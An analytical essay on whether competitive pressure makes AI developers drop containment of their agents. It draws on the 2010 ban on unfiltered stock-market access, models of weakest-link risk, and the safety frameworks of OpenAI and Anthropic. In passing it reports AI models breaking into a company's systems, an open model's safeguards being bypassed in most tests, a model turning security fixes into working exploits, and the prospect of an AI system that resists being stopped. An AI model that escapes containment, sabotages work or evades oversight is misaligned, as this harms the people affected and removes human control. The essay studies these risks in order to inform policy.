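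Insurance could make a small firm act more like a large one. In the $1 billion example, an insurer covering all the harm would have to charge a firm without restrictions at least $20 million. The firm gains $5 million by dropping its restrictions, so it would keep them if doing so lowered the premium by more than that. But a firm worth $10 million wouldn't choose to pay $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $0.2 million, so insurance would restrain it only if the law or a customer required the coverage.

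The insurer also has to know which restrictions are in place. If it charges every firm the same premium, a firm that drops its restrictions pays nothing extra, and the insurer covers the damages. For the largest disasters, as Askell and colleagues note, the harm may be more than any insurer could cover. A good way to test whether insurance restrains developers would be to check if AI companies with tighter containment pay noticeably lower premiums.

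Customers who insist on controls restrain AI developers most directly, because they can refuse to buy. Employers who lock the permission settings of coding agents want such controls, but OpenClaw's popularity and the heavy use of bypass mode show that other customers want fewer restrictions. Learning about accidents may not change this much. In the survey of 203 developers, those who knew of problems with agents were no more careful than the rest.

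Customers also demand protection mainly for themselves. A company that buys a billing agent will insist that the agent doesn't delete the company's invoices, and may pay extra for a sandbox that prevents this. The company has much less reason to pay for limits that stop the agent from breaking into a stranger's server.

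## Automated trading: firms that skipped risk checks for speed

Stockbrokers faced this problem before AI developers did. In the 2000s, some of them let customers send orders to US stock exchanges without a safety check, because the check took a fraction of a second. A mistake could then hurt people other than the broker and the customer. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey and Branwen both rely on the example of automated trading. The survey cites the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices to which rapid automated trading contributed. Trading is a better test than most analogies because a regulator later required every broker to check its orders, and researchers measured what happened.

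### How an order reaches an exchange

A US stock exchange takes orders only from its members, which must be registered brokers. A hedge fund therefore trades through a broker, and each order carries the broker's identification code. The code works like a credential, and the broker is legally responsible for every order placed with it.

Normally the order goes through the broker's computers, which automatically run a pre-trade check before sending it on. If a fund may buy at most $10 million of shares on credit and has already bought $9.9 million, the check rejects an order for another $200,000. It can also reject an order priced far from the current price, or the same order sent 500 times.

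*Land of Sponsored Access* gives typical delays, in microseconds (millionths of a second), for three routes to an exchange around the end of 2009. Its author, Lee, worked at the consultancy Aite Group.

| Route | What happens to the order on the way | Typical delay in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary electronic access | It goes through the broker's trading systems | 4,000–8,000 |
| Filtered access from a computer next to the exchange's | It skips those systems but still goes through a check | 550–750 |
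| Unfiltered access | It goes straight to the exchange | 250–350 |

Dropping the risk-check filter roughly halved the delay. The checks themselves took only about 125 microseconds, so much of the saving probably came from skipping the equipment that ran them. Such a short check would hardly matter to a trader whose other steps took a whole second, but these traders had already sped up everything else.

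Such small delays mattered because the first order to arrive got the trade. Suppose a dealer is offering 1,000 shares at $20.00 when news makes them worth $20.05, and the dealer needs 500 microseconds to withdraw the offer. A trader whose order takes 300 microseconds buys the shares and makes $50 at the dealer's expense, while one whose order takes 650 microseconds arrives after the offer has been withdrawn.

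### Unfiltered access before the ban

Traders called unfiltered access "naked" access. Its users were mostly high-frequency traders, according to Spicer's *"Naked access" now 38 pct of U.S. trading*, a Reuters report on Aite's research. Aite estimated that naked access grew from 9% of US stock trading in 2005 to 38% by late 2009. The true share is uncertain. The broker Lime Brokerage put it anywhere between 10% and 38% in a letter quoted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC, which regulates US stock markets, banned naked access that year.

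Brokers who offered naked access won customers who wanted speed, and could count those customers' orders towards the exchanges' volume discounts. Lee adds that filtered access often cost customers more, so a broker who checked less could sell a faster and cheaper service.

Defenders of letting customers bypass brokers' risk checks said that brokers vetted these customers in advance and that the customers ran their own checks. Filters could also wrongly flag strategies that place and cancel large numbers of orders. But a broker that relied on a customer's checks might not know what the customer was doing under the broker's code, and could not stop it.

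The SEC knew of brokers who refused to offer naked access because of the risk. It warned that without a ban they "could be compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it anyway. This warning, from a regulator that had consulted the industry, is very close to the second premise, that a developer gains over its rivals by removing restrictions. But it was a forecast, and competition had not yet forced every broker to drop its checks. Even by Aite's estimate, more than 60% of trading went through a filter.

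The broker was the first to bear losses from a customer's mistake. SWS Group, a Dallas firm that processed trades for others, lost $6.3 million when a client traded past its limits. The client ignored the firm's calls, according to a Wall Street Journal story that CJR quotes. A loss too large for the broker to pay would spread to the firms on the other side of the trades.

One firm's mistakes could also move prices for everyone. In September 2008, a burst of erroneous orders from one firm sent Google's shares down by as much as 93%, and many of the trades had to be undone. That firm may not have had naked access, but a filter that compared each order with the current price could have stopped such orders. The SEC calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place $720 million of orders if nobody noticed for two minutes.

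### What Rule 15c3-5 required

Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, compared naked access to "giving your car keys to a friend who doesn't have a license" (quoted in Themis Trading's *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality*, 2013). The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, and its last provisions took effect a year later.

With narrow exceptions, the rule requires brokers to check every order before it reaches an exchange or private trading venue. The check must stop orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset financial limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. Brokers must control the financial checks themselves, so a customer such as a hedge fund can't loosen its own limits. Staff must get a report of each trade immediately, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

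Under the rule, software still approves each order while staff supervise. The rule therefore resembles a law requiring something like Claude Code's auto mode more than one requiring permission prompts.

The rule applied to brokers' trades with their own money as well as to customers' orders, and the SEC estimated that it covered about 1,375 brokers. This broad coverage removed the advantage of skipping the check. A broker that added a filter alone would have lost its fastest customers to a rival, but once every broker had to have one, those customers could not switch to a broker without it. Wedbush Securities, a broker, made this argument in its letter to the SEC, which said that filters on all orders would eliminate the difference in speed. Brokers could still compete on how fast their checks ran, which is much safer than competing by skipping them.

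An exchange that tightened its rules alone also risked losing orders to other exchanges. Nasdaq got approval for its own market access rule in January 2010, then postponed it for most of a year. It may have been worried about competition or simply waiting for the SEC to act.

The SEC estimated that the rule would cost brokers about $114 million at first and $113 million a year afterwards. That is roughly $80,000 a year each, though some brokers expected to pay over $1 million. The SEC accepted that smaller brokers might merge and that some trading programs might stop working. *Market Access Rule Debated* (Flanagan, 2011) reports that Adam Afshar, who ran an automated investment firm, feared a market in which brokers traded faster than their customers. Another critic expected some trading firms to register as brokers to avoid the delay, though they would then have had to run the checks themselves.

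### What the checks did to trading

Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, studied the last step, on 30 November 2011, when brokers had to start checking customers' orders against credit and capital limits. The checks slowed orders and drove some strategies that depended on speed out of the market, and investors' trading costs fell.

In the dealer example, if the fast trader's order now takes 650 microseconds, the dealer has time to withdraw the $20.00 offer. Dealers who lose less often to faster traders can offer everyone better prices. The study found that all of the gain went to the investors who traded with the dealers.

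The *Internet Appendix to "Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity"* reports that, across the 120 stocks in the study, the share of trades that came more than 900 microseconds after a new price offer rose by 2.5 percentage points. In the five seconds after a trade, prices moved against the dealer by about half a cent less per $100 of stock, which is tiny for one trade but adds up over a whole market.

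Every US stock came under the new requirement on the same day, so something else that happened then could have caused the change. The researchers found no similar effect around the same date a year later, which makes a seasonal cause unlikely. Trading costs for US stocks also fell relative to those for similar Canadian stocks, which the rule didn't cover, although the Canadian data were less detailed.

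Themis Trading quotes a working paper by four academics that found a larger-sounding effect, a 9.6% fall in one measure of trading costs after the ban. It may be an early version of the same study, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence. *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) provides better support from a different event. Trading costs also fell on average when the trading venue IEX became an exchange and introduced a deliberate delay of 350 microseconds, about as long as the filters had added.

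### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker, accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its software failed on 1 August 2012, after Rule 15c3-5 had applied to it for a year. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

One of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August, and reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked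 the work.

On the morning of the launch, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails about an error, "Power Peg disabled", between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading started, the signal activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders long after it had filled the original orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares.

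Senior staff saw a huge position building as soon as the market opened. The account holding it had a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't displayed on the monitoring screen or connected to anything that could stop trading. Engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on Power Peg there too.

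Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of the failure. The SEC (2013) announced that the company would pay a $12 million penalty in the first enforcement action under the rule. By then, Knight's parent company had merged with another trading firm.

Branwen finds Knight's disaster unsurprising, because a firm with so few people in the loop struggles to find a fault before the losses mount. The 45 minutes of confusion fit this explanation, but the missing safeguards would hardly have slowed Knight down. A second technician could have checked the servers before the market opened, and an automated limit would have added perhaps five to ten microseconds, by Lee's figures for a single check. Nothing in the SEC's findings suggests that Knight left these safeguards out to gain speed. Knight seems to have been careless, and a firm without competitors could have been too.

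Knight's case is stronger evidence about enforcement. The rule specifically covered duplicate orders and financial limits. Knight's staff reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and decided that they complied, without considering what would happen if this program malfunctioned. The chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012. The SEC did not find until after the disaster that Knight had been breaking the rule since July 2011.

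Fear of losses also failed to make Knight take adequate precautions. In October 2011, the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when it accidentally traded on test data, and it fixed little more than that particular fault. It later lost $460 million of its own money because it lacked some cheap precautions. AI developers may likewise neglect restrictions that are plainly in their own interest.

### How far the comparison goes

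Before the ban, brokers who gave customers access to the market were in much the same position as companies that sell AI agents. Either can attract impatient customers by checking less. Sotala and Yampolskiy were right that people would not return to approving each trade. But regulators restored the checks in automated form and investors benefited, which gives some grounds for optimism.

The main weakness of the comparison is that speed is valuable for different reasons in the two markets. A fast trader gains mostly by arriving before someone else, so investors as a group would lose little or nothing from a delay that applied to everyone. A billing agent that finishes in five minutes instead of an hour helps the customer even if every rival's agent is just as fast. Slowing all agents equally would still remove the competitive advantage of skipping checks, but customers would lose speed they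 value and have more reason to evade the rule.

Orders are also easier to check than an agent's actions. Each order has a price and a size, which software can compare with a limit in microseconds. Software can't tell whether an email would do harm by checking a number against a limit, which is why auto mode needs a second AI model to judge many actions and still misses some dangerous ones. Trading firms and exchanges also log orders in a standard form, which helped the SEC reconstruct Knight's failure in detail. Developers log what their agents do, but outsiders usually can't see those logs.

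Trading losses are also limited. Knight's mistake mostly moved money from Knight to other traders, though some of them got worse prices than they should have. Exchanges can cancel some mistaken trades, as they did with Google's shares. But nobody can recall customer records once an agent has sent them to a stranger, and the harm from the disasters that Sotala and Yampolskiy feared has no such limit.

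The SEC could enforce its rule because every order had to pass through one of a few exchanges and trading venues, and the brokers who used them had to register with it. An AI agent can act through any internet connection, so there is no similar point where a regulator could require a check. The SEC's authority also ended at the border, which is why Canadian stocks made a useful comparison. This limit mattered little for trading, because anyone using an American exchange has to follow American rules. But an AI agent running abroad can reach most of the same websites as one running in the United States.

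## Why one unrestricted developer can be enough to cause the harm

The SEC's rule covered every broker who could reach an American exchange. A containment regime for AI would probably leave out some developers, and according to the fourth premise, one uncovered developer is enough to defeat it. That developer's own system might do the harm, or its rivals might relax their limits in response. Whether its system alone can defeat everyone else's precautions depends mainly on the kind of harm.

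### Sums, best efforts and weakest links

In economics, a public good is something people benefit from whether or not they helped provide it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three ways in which individual contributions to a public good can combine. The contributions may add up, or only the largest may count ("best-shot"), or only the smallest ("weakest-link").

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates these rules with a city's defences. The strength of the wall may depend on the builders' total work. If the enemy climbs over at the lowest point, the city's safety depends on whoever built that stretch. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the city's safety depends on whoever built that one.

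Now suppose ten developers of equal size sell agents, and one of them drops its restrictions.

| Harm | Whose care matters | Result if nine of ten keep their restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Agents delete their own customers' records | Everyone's, added together | About nine tenths of customers are as safe as before |
| A large cyberattack | The least careful developer's, but also the defenders' | Attackers have a tool, and the damage depends on the defence |
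| A system that no one can stop | The least careful developer's | Nobody is safe |

The cyberattack combines all three rules. Attackers can choose whichever capable system has the loosest limits, so their access depends on the weakest link. Defence depends partly on the total effort of the thousands of organisations that install patches, and partly on the best single effort, because one researcher who finds a flaw can protect everyone who installs the patch.

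Only the third harm completely fits the premise that one unrestricted developer can be enough. In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger call boxing a particular AI a "local" solution. They argue that it won't change the course of history unless something, such as an international agreement, extends it to every other AI.

Hirshleifer's theory also predicts that people neglect a public good less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, because nobody can rely on others to make up for their own neglect. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. So a developer that believed the fourth premise and expected the disaster to harm it too would have a strong reason to keep its restrictions.

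Varian shows that when the parties differ, the one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of safety for all. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, ran laboratory games in which nobody knew how much the group had to contribute. They found that this uncertainty was especially harmful under the weakest-link rule, where the smallest contribution determines the outcome for the whole group. Developers face similar uncertainty about how much containment is enough.

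### The chance that at least one developer drops its restrictions

Suppose each of n developers has the same chance p of dropping its restrictions, and each decides independently. The chance that all of them keep their restrictions is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one drops them is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 5%, this comes to 40% for 10 developers and 79% for 30. To keep the combined chance below 5% with 30 developers, p could be no more than about 1 in 600. If the 5% is a yearly chance and each year is independent, the figure for 10 developers rises to 92% over five years.

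The 5% is only an illustration, and real developers differ. Suppose nine developers each have a 1% chance of dropping their restrictions and the tenth has a 30% chance. The chance that at least one of them does so is 36%. Making the nine certain to keep their restrictions would reduce it only to 30%, whereas making the tenth as careful as the others would reduce it to about 10%.

Developers' choices are also linked, since they sell in the same markets and follow the same news. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a crisis, such as a war, and each developer has a 50% chance of dropping its restrictions if the crisis happens and no chance otherwise. Each developer still has a 5% chance overall of dropping its restrictions, but the chance that at least one does is only about 10%, whether there are 10 developers or 30.

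This kind of link makes failures rarer but larger. With 10 developers, an average of 0.5 drop their restrictions with or without the link, but in the crisis about five do so at once. The average harm from deleted invoices is therefore the same. For a system that no one can stop, a 10% chance is much better than 40%, because the first failure does all the damage. If rivals relax their restrictions only after one developer has dropped its own, the chance stays at 40%, because that figure already includes the first developer to drop them.

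### The unilateralist's curse

One developer may drop the restrictions even if every developer wants only what is best for the world. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg considered a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

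Suppose five developers each consider giving a new system free access to the internet. Doing so would cause $1 billion more harm than good, but nobody knows that. Their estimates of the net benefit, in billions of dollars, are −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.3 and +0.4. The average is −0.86, close to the true value of −1. But the fifth developer expects a gain and goes ahead.

In the model, each estimate is the true value plus a random, independent error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1 billion, a single developer makes this mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer makes it is about half with four developers and 82% with ten.

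Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many others could have released rabbits but hadn't.

Greed and competition would both make the curse worse, though it can occur without either. If the hope of profit raised each of the five developers' estimates by half a billion dollars, the chance that at least one went ahead would rise from 58% to 84%.

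Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share what they know, defer to a group decision, or require a higher estimate of the benefit before acting alone. Suppose the actions that developers consider are worth zero on average, and their values vary as much as the developers' errors in estimating them. Each of two developers should then go ahead only if its estimate is above $0.54 billion. With four developers, the threshold rises to $1 billion.

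*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply to common readings of the paper, takes the last suggestion further. A rational actor notices that its choice matters only if everyone else has held back, and that their restraint is evidence against the action. The reply gives an example with 15 actors whose first impressions are right 75% of the time. If each followed its impression, at least one would take a harmful action 99% of the time. Rational actors with a favourable impression would go ahead only about 15% of the time, which reduces the chance of a harmful action to about 43%, but they would also miss a good opportunity about 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong about 2% of the time.

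A developer can draw this lesson from its rivals' restraint only if they had the same option and judged it by the same standard. A rival may have held back because its lawyers were nervous or because its system wasn't ready. One commenter on the post noted that errors may not be independent either. Developers that rely on the same safety tests will tend to make the same mistakes. If they all made exactly the same error, the chance in the five-developer example would stay at 16% no matter how many developers there were.

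### What else has to go wrong

An unrestricted system will cause a disaster only if it is capable enough to do the damage, defences fail to absorb the harm, and nobody stops it in time. Suppose there is a 40% chance that some developer removes the restrictions on its system. If there is then a 50% chance that the system is capable enough, a 20% chance that defences fail, and a 50% chance that nobody stops it in time, the chance of disaster is 2%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a catastrophe can be much less likely than the release of an unrestricted system.

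People can stop a billing agent by shutting down the machine it runs on, but only if they know something is wrong. OpenAI took a week to learn that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A system that had copied itself to other people's computers would be even harder to stop.

A developer's capability depends partly on whether it can get a strong model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download, change and run it. Each user decides whether to contain it. If 10,000 groups ran such a model and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting it act directly on the world, at least one almost certainly would. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users,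 ban them or withdraw the model.

Open-weight models are now months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Labs may have reached those scores earlier with private models, so open-weight models could be further behind the labs' strongest systems.

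Estimates for hacking ability vary more. AISI found that two leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a newer model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The measured lag also depends on the test. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

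On any of these estimates, people will be able to run something close to today's best public models without restrictions within about a year, but the leading developers will have better models by then. The lag therefore matters most for harms that require a fixed level of skill, such as breaking into a hospital that hasn't updated its software, and less for harms that require outdoing defenders, who may be using stronger systems.

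### What happened after GLM-5.3

The release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the closest thing so far to a real test of whether one unrestricted developer can be enough to cause the harm. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability. Less than five months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model could also build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Z.ai also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used the model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

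Z.ai alone had therefore made the restriction on Mythos Preview much less useful, even though Anthropic kept to it. Z.ai gave people a tool rather than an AI acting on its own, so this case tests how far a dangerous ability can spread and whether defences can cope with it, but not what would happen if a system resisted being stopped.

Contained and restricted systems did help defenders. Through Project Glasswing, defenders using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Just Security reports that the programme gave access to 11 founding partners and 40 other organisations, and that OpenAI ran a parallel programme. Defenders don't need an unrestricted agent to find a flaw in code, because a sandboxed agent can search a copy of it.

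But a repair doesn't protect users until someone installs it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used the fixes to identify the flaws and built working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each.

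Attackers can also concentrate their spending. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that if the most powerful AI remains expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford to use it on all their systems, while attackers can still target just some of them. At $1,000 per program, a company would spend $2 million to check 2,000 programs, while an attacker who picked a vulnerable one could get in for $1,000.

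Tight restrictions can also hinder defence. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, guardrails stopped the leading American models from helping, so the company used GLM-5.2, an earlier open model from Z.ai. Those guardrails limited what the models would answer rather than what they could access, but they show that a cautious developer can leave defenders worse equipped.

By late October, a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures had led some people to speak of "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, wrote that the risks had started to materialize, but took reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system was working. Two months is a short trial, but so far one developer has been enough to spread a dangerous ability without overwhelming the defence.

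### What a delay is worth

A containment regime that one developer can break may still be useful while it lasts. The restriction on Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months, and AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. The flaws defenders repaired in those months stayed repaired after GLM-5.3 appeared.

The delay is longer when careful developers are further ahead, and its value depends on how people use it. Turchin and Denkenberger hoped that a leading project could use its "safety time gap" to work on safety before others caught up. They thought Google might be one to two years ahead. Raschka's figure of 93 days leaves far less time. Three months may be enough to repair a browser, but probably not to replace the old software in a country's hospitals.

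### The case that harms will be gradual

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that one developer's decision could be so decisive. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity did, because people and institutions are slow to adopt new methods even when the technology improves quickly. Harms would then appear gradually, giving society time to respond. They recommend building resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm, rather than trying to keep AI in a few hands. They consider such restrictions hard to enforce and likely to create single points of failure.

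If this argument is right, neither a capable system nor a failed defence is likely to cause a sudden catastrophe. The argument is convincing for the billing agent. A company that connects an agent to its accounts will probably start with a few customers, notice the missing invoices and restrict the agent. Even if one developer sells the agent with no limits, customers have to adopt it one at a time.

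The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because criminals can start using a new model without waiting for an organization to approve it. Slow adoption may therefore hurt defenders more than attackers. The Firefox experiment showed this on a small scale, since a fix existed but users didn't have it yet. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that automated searches for flaws have long helped defenders, and that the response in October showed resilience because it worked despite the strain.

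The deepest disagreement with Sotala and Yampolskiy is about whether an unstoppable system is realistic. If such a system can't exist, or if many organisations could always limit what it did, the weakest-link rule never applies in full. Experience with today's agents can't settle this, because people can still contain or repair those agents' failures.

### Byrnes on stopping while AI only answers questions

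If one developer could cause a catastrophe, no safety method would be enough unless every developer used it. This includes methods that make an AI want what people want. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore class both alignment and boxing as local solutions. The risk from a single developer is a reason to prefer another method to containment only if developers would give up less by using that method.

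The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes used this point to defend oracle AI in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*. Branwen had argued that economic incentives would make it very hard for everyone to agree never to build agents. Byrnes replied that however powerful a safe system is, someone will be tempted to try a more powerful and less safe one, so people will have to solve the coordination problem at some stage. He asked why they shouldn't do so at the oracle stage, since oracles could already provide many of the benefits, including new technology and advice on building safer systems.

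Byrnes also thought that an agreement would be easier to keep at that stage. "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen" is a simple rule that outside auditors might verify, whereas a rule about how much an agent may affect the world would be vague. And if a company already had a powerful agent, a rogue employee could make it stop asking for permission. Turning an oracle into such an agent would probably take more work, though he wasn't sure how much. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the conversion would be relatively easy, which would remove much of this advantage.

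Byrnes assumed that researchers could build a safe oracle that gave honest answers, and he defended oracles only against the objection that they couldn't compete. One commenter argued that people who remain "in the loop" may make little practical difference. Deciding when the rule starts to apply is another problem, because a company that has profited from each upgrade to its automated systems will insist that the next one is still too narrow to count as AGI, especially if a competitor would gain from its restraint. Byrnes accepted that his argument would be moot if coordination were impossible at any stage.

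Byrnes said he had low confidence when he wrote the post, and added in 2022 that it contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking. Developers already sell agents that send email and spend money, which is past the stage where he wanted to stop. His rule allowed narrow automated systems, so a government could still apply it to much more capable ones. But companies would then have to take away access that their customers rely on, which is harder than never granting it.

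## How one developer's choice loosens the limits of others

A developer that drops its restrictions can end a containment regime without causing an accident. Suppose ten developers of equal size sell billing agents. One drops its restrictions, and each year its faster agents attract a fifth of its rivals' remaining customers. After three years it has 54% of the market, so unrestricted agents do more than half of the work even though the other nine developers have kept their restrictions.

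The nine may not keep their restrictions that long. Each loses business by keeping them, and each can argue that its restraint no longer protects anyone. Some AI companies make a version of this argument in their safety frameworks, which describe what they will do as their models become more dangerous.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the "high" level in an area such as cybersecurity, and during development as well if the model reaches the "critical" level. Containment can be one of these safeguards, and OpenAI's examples include restricting a model's permissions so that it can't take harmful actions even if it tries.

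The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in one of these areas if another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

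This reasoning applies better to some harms than others. If criminals can already get a hacking model with no safeguards, a second, equally capable model adds little. But if agents do harm through their own mistakes, the second developer's agents add as much harm as the first's. A sandbox mainly guards against what a developer's own agents might do, so a rival's lax safeguards are a weaker excuse for removing a sandbox than for relaxing a filter on dangerous answers.

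The promise to stay more protective than the rival keeps safeguards from falling indefinitely but still permits a large drop. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival's rate 3. OpenAI could go down to 4, and so could every other developer that made the same promise, but none could go lower unless the rival did.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks because each developer would apply it separately. If eight developers each added half a percentage point to the chance of a disaster, they would add four points together, even though each might call its own share too small to matter.

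Fortune (2025) reported that the clause about rivals drew criticism when it appeared. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment", because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The same objection applies to the clause, since OpenAI's own leaders would decide whether a change in risk was meaningful.

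### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required the company to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that requirement. Williams and Freund call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

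Anthropic says its previous policy committed it to making its own models acceptably safe whether or not other developers did the same. It now thinks this could backfire, because if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

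This is very close to the fourth premise, except that no unrestricted developer had to appear. Anthropic changed its policy because it expected that somebody would be careless. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators stepping in.

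Anthropic replaced the old promise with several that depend on its competitors. They apply to models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to AI research dramatically speeds up progress. In the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the promises to delay such models work out as follows:

| | All competitors near the same level have strong safety measures | At least one does not |
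|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic is clearly ahead** | It delays until it can make a strong case that its model is safe, or until it loses its lead | The same |
| **The race is close** | It delays until its safeguards are at least as good as its competitors' | No promise to delay |

The lower right-hand cell is the situation that Sotala and Yampolskiy worried about. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even there, and it clarified in an April revision that it remains free to do so. But it has not committed to pausing in that situation, so a rival can't rely on it to do so.

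The two companies also put the burden of proof in opposite places. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival is careless. Anthropic promises to delay in a close race only if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful. If neither company can tell how careful its rivals are, which is common, OpenAI's requirements stay in force, but Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't apply.

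Anthropic's condition also becomes harder to meet as the number of competitors grows, because a single careless one is enough to break it.

Anthropic still expects to carry out some plans whatever its rivals do, such as maintaining its current protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It is less firm about containing the agents it uses internally. For agents with enough access to sabotage important work, it recommends that developers show that serious sabotage won't happen, probably by restricting and monitoring the agents. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it.

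### Critics of the change

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

A company known for caution can also weaken its rivals' promises by withdrawing its own, even if it remains careful in practice.

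The best defence of the change is that a promise is worth little if the company would abandon it under pressure. Governments and competitors might rely on the promise and then find, when it mattered most, that it no longer held. A modest promise that Anthropic keeps would be better. But Anthropic rewrote the old promise before the situation it feared had arisen, so critics have some reason to expect it to rewrite the new ones too.

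### Whether matching a rival can support restraint

A developer can sometimes deter a rival from loosening its limits by threatening to do the same. Shops use a similar tactic when they promise to match any competitor's price. The competitor then has less reason to cut its prices, because a cut won't win it many customers.

In the prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B, B gains $1 million a year by dropping its restrictions until A does the same, and loses $1 million a year after that. Suppose they expect to compete for three years. If A responds after six months, B gains $0.5 million and then loses $2.5 million, so B should keep its restrictions. If A takes two years to respond, B gains $2 million and loses only $1 million, so B should drop them.

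The threat therefore works only if A notices quickly and B expects a response. OpenAI's clause is poorly designed as a deterrent because rigorous confirmation takes time, OpenAI says only that it "could" respond, and it promises to remain stricter than its rival, which would leave the rival with some of its advantage. These features also make the clause safer, because OpenAI is less likely to loosen its safeguards over a rumour.

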